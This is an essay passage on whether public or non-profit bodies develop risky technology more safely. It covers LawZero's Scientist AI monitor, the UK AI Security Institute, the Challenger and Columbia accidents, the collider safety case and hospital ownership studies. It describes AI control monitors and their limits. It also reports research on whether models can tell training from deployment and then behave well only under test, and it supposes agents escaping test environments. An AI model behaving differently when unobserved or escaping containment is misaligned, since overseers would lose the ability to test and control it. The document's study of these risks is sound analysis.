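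The Predictor can answer directly or work through possible explanations generated by a second component, the Explainer. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will fail this year, and one explanation is that its steel has corroded. If the chance of corrosion is 20%, and the bridge would fail with a probability of 10% if corroded and 1% if sound, the overall chance of failure is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. If the Predictor's direct answer were 10%, its two answers would be inconsistent, and training penalises such inconsistencies. Today's language models often fail simpler checks. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier research that found they violate the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

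### Keeping goals out of the training

An accurate Predictor could still be dangerous if it learned to make its forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly on purpose. To prevent this, developers must never reward the Predictor during training for what happens after people use its answers. They have to train it on a fixed dataset and may not choose between versions by comparing results after release. People can still ask the Predictor what effect one of its answers would have, because forecasting an effect does not require preferring it.

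Bengio and colleagues express this rule mathematically by imagining a swap between futures that were equally likely in advance, such as turning every future coin toss from heads to tails. If the swap changes which Predictor the training favours, the training is not neutral between those futures and breaks the rule. They concede that it is hard to check from the outside whether a system meets this requirement.

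Ordinary computer code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the Predictor's answers. Before releasing an answer, the code asks the Predictor how likely a particular harm, H, would be with and without the release. It then calculates

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If Δ reaches a limit, α, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7. With a limit of 0.1, the chance could rise from 1% to only about 1.1%, so the system would refuse.

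Small risks can add up, though. If the effects of separate answers simply accumulated, 100 answers with a Δ of 0.09 each would pass the check individually but together raise the chance of harm from 1% to almost 99%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, but leave the details for later.

The same check could work on another developer's AI agent. In the original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a Scientist AI examines each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the predicted probability of harm is too high. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the update causes damage. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this as one component of a wider system that would also need independent checks and operational controls.

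### What LawZero has proved and tested

The main safety result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a chosen harm too far even with the check in place. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. They then prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at first and training made dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

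The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to establish that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes in the same direction. They imagine a Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 users. The Predictor would have to misjudge about 100 conversation turns per user, or 10,000 in total. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

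But the same neural network makes all 10,000 judgements. If it tended to underestimate slow psychological harm, most of its mistakes would have the same cause, and the chance would be vastly higher. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only an illustration and that their proof doesn't assume independence, so R has no numerical value. They concede that nobody can calculate either quantity in practice. Testers could disprove the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove it.

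Most of the evidence so far is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues describe what sorting the data must achieve, but they have no finished method for doing it and leave the experiments to future work. The paper also excludes misuse by people, mistakes caused by missing data, and the safety of agents that others might build around a Predictor. Even so, by January 2026 Bengio had become "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few researchers who worry about catastrophe share his view.

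LawZero researchers have also published experiments in which existing language models recognised two kinds of random disturbance to their internal signals, dropout and noise. Developers use dropout mainly during training and sometimes add noise when a finished model is running. LawZero discusses whether a model could use this difference to work out that it is being trained. Such a model could behave well in training and differently afterwards, which would make ordinary tests less reliable.

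### What critics doubt

To supervise the most capable agents, Scientist AI has to be about as capable as they are. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio making this point. He hopes a working small version will convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of current frontier models.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) bases an objection on this requirement. If the supervisor is as capable as the untrusted agent and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the agent. The paper also gives mathematical reasons why no filter can reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful system. An imperfect filter may still be worth having if nobody treats it as a guarantee. People would keep using agents because companies already sell them and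 customers already rely on them, so a supervisor would have to work with existing agents.

Some critics of the 2025 proposal thought that training a Predictor to ignore the effects of its own answers would make it less accurate, because those answers change the world. Bengio and colleagues now treat each released answer as an event whose effects the Predictor can forecast. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that the plan neglects the consequences of success and would end in the same failures as AI agents. A very accurate Predictor would be useful to anyone who wanted to add their own goals to it, and the safety proof does not cover that case.

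### The UK institute's money and access

AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. OpenAI raised enough in March 2026 to cover that budget for more than a thousand years. But AISI has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, and AI companies let it test their models before release. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 advanced models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

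AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says it can "operate like a startup" inside government. It adds an allowance for technical skills to the usual civil-service salary, and its advertised packages for researchers have ranged from about £65,000 to £145,000. This is generous for the British civil service but far below what a frontier company can offer in salary and shares. AISI has shown that a public body can recruit good researchers without matching those offers, at least when it needs a hundred or so of them.

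In July 2026, the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because the model may do much better with more computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A company that calls its model safe based on a small test therefore has less evidence than it appears to have.

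The October finding affects developers who publish their models' weights. AISI examined open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that the removal worked and left useful abilities largely intact, but that others might be able to undo it with further training. Apertus's developers regard keeping dangerous knowledge out of the data as the only lasting protection. The result gives them a reason to test that idea, though it doesn't refute it, because protein models differ from language models.

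AISI loses no sales by publishing such results, but it depends on the companies for voluntary access and cannot stop a release. If it embarrassed a company too often, the company could give it less time with the next model, or none. A commercial tester that needs repeat business faces a stronger version of this pressure.

The institute also shares experts with LawZero. Bengio sits on the institute's advisory board, and LawZero's *Team* page lists the institute's chief scientist. The overlap is natural because few people have the necessary knowledge, but the two bodies may share blind spots.

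### Ministers change the subject

The British government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, it renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services.

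AISI could still study the most catastrophic dangers, and it continues to list alignment and control among its subjects. Some people who fear those dangers may have welcomed the narrower focus. But people wrongly denied loans by AI systems lost a potential ally because political priorities changed, rather than because evidence showed that bias had become less harmful.

The American change went further. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre still tests models for national security risks and studies foreign systems, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its new duties include opposing foreign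 regulation that the administration considers a burden on American technology.

That last duty could make the centre less willing to publish bad news, because a finding that an American model is dangerous would help foreign regulators argue for the rules the centre has to oppose. The centre has no customers, so its conflict of interest comes entirely from politics.

Ministers were able to redirect both bodies without dismissing anyone or cutting a budget. A private company can also change its priorities quickly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. But Anthropic was worried about its competitors, while the two governments wanted their safety bodies to fit a policy of encouraging the AI industry.

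The institute's closeness to the prime minister also gives it influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. She can take a warning directly to someone with the power to act on it. But this access also makes it easier for a prime minister to tell the institute which warnings are unwelcome.

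### Why neither body has faced a developer's choice

LawZero and AISI are good evidence that governments and donors can fund safety work that a company might neglect. Their restraint is much weaker evidence of how a public-interest developer would behave when building frontier models. AISI has no model to release, so when it warns of a danger, others bear the losses from waiting. Like the safety-research versions of a "CERN for AI", it can provide knowledge but cannot make developers use it.

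LawZero could later run short of money, as OpenAI did in 2017. Training a Predictor capable of supervising frontier agents would require frontier-scale computing, and by Epoch AI's estimates C$300 million would not cover the cost. LawZero could ask governments to pay, as Bengio suggests, or license its method to a company that already has the computers. If it licensed the method, the company would probably decide when the system was ready.

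If governments paid for a full-scale Predictor, LawZero would own a model valuable for science, business and military planning. Its weights would need protection from theft, since the proof of its safety assumes that nobody misuses it. If LawZero's researchers then asked for another six months of tests, the ministers who had paid for sovereign AI might be impatient, and companies might be selling unsupervised agents in the meantime. Waiting could leave those agents unsupervised for longer, so even a board that cared only about safety would find the decision difficult.

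## NASA's shuttle and CERN's collider

Unlike LawZero and AISI, NASA and CERN have had to decide whether to go ahead with something dangerous of their own. Governments paid for NASA's space shuttle and CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and neither body had shareholders. Two crews died in shuttle accidents. The collider has run without disaster, although some people feared it could destroy the Earth. These cases show how public bodies judge dangers that they create themselves. Two cases can't show whether public bodies have more accidents than companies, which is a question for statistics.

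### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed to hold back hot gas in a joint of one of the two booster rockets. A private company, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

A warning about the boosters had to pass from Thiokol to Marshall, then to the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, and then to Jesse Moore at NASA's headquarters. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no back-up, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal eroded badly in 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal restriction on launches and then waived it six times in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

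The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, reconstructed the evening before the launch. The forecast was about −3°C, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would harden the O-rings and make them seal the joint too slowly. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a hardened ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, when the O-rings were at about 12°C, far more hot gas than usual had leaked past the first of the joint's two rings.

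Thiokol raised the problem in a telephone conference at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to alert Aldrich.

In a second conference, which began at 8:45 pm, Thiokol clearly recommended against launching below 12°C. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled". Mulloy complained that on the eve of a launch the company was inventing a new launch rule that might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. But Hardy said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

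Thiokol's managers instead asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again, with sketches and photographs of the damaged seals. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended a launch.

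Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. Boisjoly couldn't prove it either. When Marshall asked him to put numbers on his concern, he had none, though he had been trying since October to get better data on how cold affected the rings.

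At about 11:30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the issue a matter for his own level, and one that he and Thiokol had settled. At 5 am, they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the O-rings, but he was outside the chain of command for launches and passed nothing on. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later said he would not have launched if he had known.

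This is an example of diffusion of responsibility. Marshall's managers relied on Thiokol's signature, Thiokol's managers deferred to Marshall's engineering judgement, and the people with authority over the whole mission thought there was nothing to decide. The Rogers Commission criticised Marshall's managers for tending to keep serious problems to themselves. They seem to have been protecting the schedule and their own authority, since a delay would not have lost them any sales.

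But the commission found that Thiokol, a private company, had reversed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. If the commission was right, revenue pressure influenced the launch decision through the contractor, even though NASA did not need to make a profit. A public AI laboratory could face the same pressure if it relied on a company to certify its chips, security or models.

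### How NASA got used to damage

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book about the launch decision, published ten years after the disaster. She called what she found the normalisation of deviance. People see something that their own rules treat as a fault, look into it, and decide that the risk is acceptable. When nothing terrible happens, they come to regard the fault as normal, and the next, slightly worse fault looks like a small step from there.

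The O-rings fit this description well. Their designers did not intend them to erode at all. After several flights with erosion, Marshall reported it to higher levels only as another instance that was no cause for concern. Aldrich found afterwards that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so nobody filed the reports that would have alerted him. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within the range of earlier flights.

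Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, gives an example of this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because, in an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut as deep as its full radius. Feynman replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood what caused the erosion, so nobody could say that it would stop at a third next time.

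Vaughan's explanation is more worrying for supporters of public-interest developers than deliberate recklessness would be, because NASA could have replaced managers who knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Normalisation can happen to conscientious people who follow their procedures, whoever owns the organisation. Without revenue pressure, a public developer would have one less reason to explain away faults, but its staff could still get used to faults that had done no harm so far.

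### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The historical record supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate for well-tested designs below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. They said that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

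Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines alone would cause a mission to fail. An independent engineer said 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, engineers at Rocketdyne, the private manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. The company's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's engineers, as critics of commerce would expect, but NASA's managers were ten times more optimistic than the company's engineers.

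The shuttle made 135 flights before NASA retired it in 2011, and two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. NASA changed the shuttle after each accident, so using a single rate for all flights is a simplification, but no plausible adjustment would make the managers' estimate consistent with the two losses.

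Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have sincerely believed it, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their engineers. Or they may have wanted to convince the government of NASA's success "in order to ensure the supply of funds". The second explanation resembles a company exaggerating its product's safety to win customers, except that Congress, which funded NASA, was also responsible for overseeing it.

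### Columbia and the shrinking budget

After the Challenger disaster, NASA spent 32 months redesigning and testing the boosters before it flew the shuttle again. The whole recovery, including a replacement shuttle, cost about $12 billion. With government backing, NASA could survive a delay that might have bankrupted a company. Although the shuttle was a government program, it had also done some commercial work launching private satellites, which President Reagan ended after the disaster.

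On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) puts as much blame on NASA's culture as on the foam. By the time of the accident, according to the board, several problems from before the Challenger disaster had returned, including schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected faults. NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters, as the Rogers Commission recommended, but had never given it direct authority over safety across the agency.

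Money was a large part of the problem. NASA lost its strongest political purpose when the Cold War ended, and its budget stopped growing, but it kept its ambitious plans. The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. From 1994, the White House required NASA to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, in which the shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

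The shuttle's workforce, including contractors' employees, also fell, from about 30,000 people in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. Some of the earliest cuts came from a belief that NASA had overreacted to the Challenger disaster by adding too many layers of inspection. In 1995, an advisory committee called the shuttle a "mature and reliable system" and recommended a smaller safety organisation and much less supervision by NASA. The agency's own safety panel warned that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps", but NASA followed the committee's advice.

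In 1996, a company owned by Lockheed Martin and Rockwell took over much of the shuttle's operation, including safety inspections that NASA staff used to do. Its contract made safety a condition for any performance fee, but also rewarded on-time launches and let the company keep 35% of any savings. NASA had again brought commercial incentives into a public programme, this time to satisfy politicians who wanted a cheaper government.

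The schedule was also political. Node 2, the space station's next major part, had to reach orbit by a date that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered an artificial requirement, and the station could not grow unless shuttles flew. The board also lists the compromises NASA had made to get the shuttle approved among the organisational causes of the accident.

This history weakens the second step of the argument for public-interest developers, that a developer without revenue pressure can wait. NASA could wait after a disaster, when the whole country was watching. In ordinary years, its sponsors wanted more flights for less money, and NASA risked losing the programme if it refused. A public AI laboratory with a flat budget and a model it had promised to deliver would be in a similar position, especially if its costs rose as fast as the cost of training frontier models.

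### Is an open inquiry enough?

Defenders of public bodies can reply that the public knows about these failures because NASA was a public agency. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published transcripts of hearings in which named managers had to explain their decisions. The House Committee on Science and Technology also investigated, reviewing the work of both the commission and NASA. After the second disaster, Gehman, Barry and colleagues investigated for nearly seven months, and their *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* examined NASA's budgets, politics and management as well as the foam. The board had 13 members and about 120 investigators. By comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can check how long the company delayed its next model.

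The reply is a strong one, because these inquiries produced much of what safety experts now know about how organisations fail, and an AI developer can read their reports for free. But governments also hold public inquiries into plane crashes and oil spills at private companies. Whether an open inquiry happens depends at least as much on the law and public anger as on who owns the organisation. Governments could also require open inquiries into serious AI accidents, whoever caused them.

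The changes that follow an inquiry also have to outlast people's memory of the accident. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the Columbia board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the next flight. The board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It had good reason, since the Rogers Commission had investigated NASA thoroughly and many of the old problems had returned within 17 years.

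People can also learn from a disaster only if enough of them survive it. The worst fears about CERN's collider, like the worst fears about AI, are of an accident that would kill everyone.

### Could the collider have destroyed the Earth?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes beams of particles together in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border, at higher energies than any earlier machine. According to some theories in which space has extra dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at tiny distances for these collisions to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation, and in 2001 two physicists suggested using colliders to test whether it exists. Critics then asked how CERN could be sure that a black hole would evaporate and not sink into the Earth and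 grow.

The main argument that the collider is safe comes from cosmic rays. For billions of years, particles from space, some at energies above the collider's, have hit Earth's atmosphere, the Sun, the Moon and every visible star. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) write in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that these bodies would no longer exist if such collisions made anything dangerous.

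The argument has a gap. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision makes flies on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and a black hole could come out slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. In 2008, Steven Giddings, an American physicist, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN filled the gap with three further arguments:

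1. Several separate physical theories imply that such black holes decay quickly.
2. A stable black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had made it, and the Earth has survived. Only black holes that lose their charge could be both harmless in nature and dangerous in the collider, and physicists think it unlikely that a black hole could lose its charge but be unable to decay.
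3. Very dense stars, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars, would stop even uncharged black holes. If those black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument still works if the ones before it fail. That makes the case much stronger than a single long calculation would be.

### Who wrote the safety reports?

CERN asked six physicists, most of whom worked elsewhere, to study the collider's safety, and in 2003 they reported finding no danger. Ellis and colleagues updated that work in 2008, shortly before the collider started. Four of the five physicists who wrote the update worked at CERN. One of the four, Mangano, had also co-written the paper behind its main argument about black holes. The Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside physicists that advises CERN's governing council, reviewed the 2008 report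 and endorsed it.

Nothing suggests that these people were dishonest, and their argument is public, so any physicist can check it for mistakes. But CERN had chosen to build the machine long before anyone wrote either report. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the American legal scholar Eric Johnson, dates that decision to 1991. By 2003, the collider had become the laboratory's main project. A finding of serious danger would have ended it after governments had spent much of the money.

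Outside reviewers could not be wholly independent either. Johnson notes that nearly 9,000 physicists took part in CERN's experiments and that CERN claimed half the world's particle physicists as users. Anyone who knew enough to judge the collider was likely to want its results or to work with people who did. Critics who sincerely feared for their lives had an interest too.

### How far can anyone trust a tiny probability?

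CERN's physicists didn't publish a probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke in a talk of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number should not reassure anyone by itself. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that people actually face is

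P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change the total, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

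A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. They also give the example of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, whose safety report relied on an estimated risk below two in a billion per year. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only ask the question on a planet that has escaped such disasters. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists had been right that the collider was safe, though their argument was wrong.

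Ord and colleagues calculate how unlikely a disaster at the LHC would have to be to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They could not see how anyone would justify that number without a further argument.

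The weak point is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A physicist could say that 1 in 1,000 is absurdly high for something that contradicts several independent theories. Ord and colleagues accept that more arguments would help, and praise Giddings and Mangano's argument for this reason. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail together only once in a million times. Arguments by the same few people are rarely that independent, so Ord and colleagues recommend setting a "red" team, which tries to demonstrate a danger, against a "blue" team, which tries to assess it objectively.

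The collider's safe record since then is weak evidence of whose estimate was right, because a disaster was very unlikely under either one. Treating that record as proof of safety would repeat the mistake NASA's officials made when they took 24 successful flights as proof that the shuttle was safe.

### Could anyone have stopped the collider?

Lawsuits by people who feared the collider failed before any judge ruled on whether it was dangerous. CERN is immune from legal proceedings in its host countries, France and Switzerland, under the agreements that set it up. A court in Hawaii dismissed a case against the US Department of Energy in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction.

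Johnson explains that a judge who did hear such a case would have struggled to decide it. Courts usually weigh the likely harm against the cost of stopping a project, but the destruction of the Earth would outweigh any cost. No judge can check the physics, and nearly every expert witness has a stake in the result. Johnson suggests that a court could instead examine questions judges understand better, such as whether the experts were biased, whether they were too ready to believe each other, and how likely their kind of theory is to turn out wrong. He expected similar cases to arise from other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines.

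That left CERN's council, where each of the 20 member countries had one vote and a simple majority decided most questions. A single worried government could have asked for a delay but not imposed one. Diffusion of responsibility is hard to show here, because nobody inside CERN is known to have given a warning like Boisjoly's. If someone had, each government would probably have asked its own particle physicists for advice, and many of them would have been waiting for the collider to start.

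A "CERN for AI" with CERN's legal status would also be largely beyond the reach of the courts. Someone harmed by a company's model can at least sue, even if the claim fails because it was filed too late, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did. Governments have good reasons to protect a joint laboratory from lawsuits in 20 countries, but copying CERN's immunity would remove one of the few outside checks on the laboratory, and they would need to replace that check.

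### Who would check a public AI laboratory?

A public AI laboratory would probably face both kinds of risk. Some would resemble the shuttle's, where small failures give warning of larger ones. If its agents sometimes escaped a test environment without doing harm, the staff might come to treat the escapes as a maintenance issue, as NASA did with cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. Other risks would resemble the collider's, where the first real failure could leave no chance to correct it. For those, the laboratory would have to rely on argument, without any equivalent of the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions that supported CERN's case.

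The laboratory should also expect its safety arguments to seem stronger than they are. The probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ that LawZero's researchers gave as an illustration would have the same defect as Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ if used as a real estimate. This correction matters less for AI in general, because many experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are already far from tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out. It matters most when a laboratory claims that a particular model is almost certainly safe.

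*Big Bang, Low Bar* also compares warnings about AI with those of Thiokol's engineers, who likewise had no large trials to draw on and had to rely on imprecise expert judgement. It argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less proof people should need before acting on a warning. At Thiokol, the engineers were instead expected to prove the danger, and something similar can happen without pressure from a customer. When the Swiss team tested Apertus, the default was to release it unless the tests gave a reason to stop. This did little harm with a model that was weak at science, but it would be dangerous with a frontier model.

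Staff who built a model are badly placed to judge it, and CERN's experience suggests that outside experts may be hard to find. Most people who understand frontier models work for AI companies, which could gain if a public rival were delayed or made mistakes. In Britain, the obvious alternative is AISI's staff, who already test other people's models. They would be less convincing as judges of a laboratory that their own ministers had founded and promised to voters. Under the CFG blueprint, independent boards would advise but member countries would have the final say, so people who wanted to go ahead could still be the ones deciding how to respond to a warning.

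NASA had a better approach to the shuttle's flight software. Feynman found that the team that wrote it handed each finished version to a separate group, which took "an adversary attitude" and tested it as a customer would. The programmers treated any error this group found as serious and studied how it had got through. The group had found unexpected errors only about six times in the software's history. Feynman saw no sign of the gradual decline in standards that had affected the boosters and the engines.

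A public AI laboratory could copy this arrangement without waiting for a treaty or a new agency. It would need testers who gain nothing from a release, a rule that any failure they find counts against the model until someone explains it, and a testing budget that managers can't cut. When Feynman visited, NASA's managers had recently suggested cutting back the software tests because they were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

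## Public, non-profit and for-profit operators compared

In several industries, many operators do the same risky work under different kinds of owner, so researchers can compare their safety records. They have compared deaths in hospitals and nursing homes, violations of clean-air and drinking-water rules, and emergency shutdowns at nuclear reactors. Nobody has made such a comparison for AI developers, so any conclusion about them is an inference from other industries.

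The studies also test only part of the argument for public-interest developers. Non-profit hospitals and town water utilities don't have to pay investors a return, but they still need revenue from treating patients and selling water. Comparing them with companies can show what happens when no owner profits from cutting corners, but not how an organisation behaves when it needs no income from customers.

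### Hospitals

A 2002 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, compared deaths at private for-profit and private non-profit hospitals in the United States. According to *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of such reviews, similar adult patients were 2% more likely to die at the for-profit hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). So for every 1,000 deaths at non-profit hospitals, about 1,020 would occur at for-profit hospitals treating the same patients.

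The data covered about 38 million patients, but there was less independent evidence than that number suggests. *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (Ferguson, 2002), written for a Canadian Senate committee, counts 14 sets of results from 12 studies. Most of them used records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and some covered the same years, so the same hospitals and some of the same patients appear several times. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the interval, which already comes close to zero.

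The main weakness of the result is that the two kinds of hospital may treat different patients. The studies adjusted for how ill patients were, but administrative records measure illness only roughly. In the studies that gave results both with and without this adjustment, non-profit hospitals looked better with it, which suggests that their patients were sicker. If so, any remaining error would tend to understate the for-profit hospitals' disadvantage.

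Staffing probably explains some of the gap. In two of the studies, also adjusting for the number of skilled staff reduced the extra risk at for-profit hospitals, from 6% to 4% in one and from 3% to 1% in the other. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, a newer American study, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals called their staffing levels unsafe, compared with 54% at non-profit hospitals. These figures reflect nurses' opinions. The for-profit hospitals also had much higher operating margins, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain any understaffing.

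The gap is larger for dialysis, where machines clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. *Does Ownership Matter?* reports a 9% higher risk of death at for-profit dialysis centres (interval 5% to 12%), and the same increase in the three best-adjusted studies.

Newer evidence on heart attacks points the other way. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of patients died in hospital at for-profit hospitals and 6.53% at non-profit ones, a difference too large to be chance given the sample size. But these figures leave out deaths after discharge, and patients from for-profit hospitals were more likely to need unplanned readmission within 30 days. The small gap in raw death rates could also come from small differences between the patients. Still, the result is a good reason to treat the 2% figure as uncertain.

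### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private-equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied how patients fared when such firms bought American nursing homes. Their data cover 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes.

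In a simple before-and-after comparison, the death rate at nursing homes bought by private equity rose by 0.3 percentage points compared with homes it had not bought. About 18% of patients died during their stay or in the 90 days after it, so this is a relative increase of about 2%. But the homes that were bought also took in healthier patients after the sale, which would hide some of the harm.

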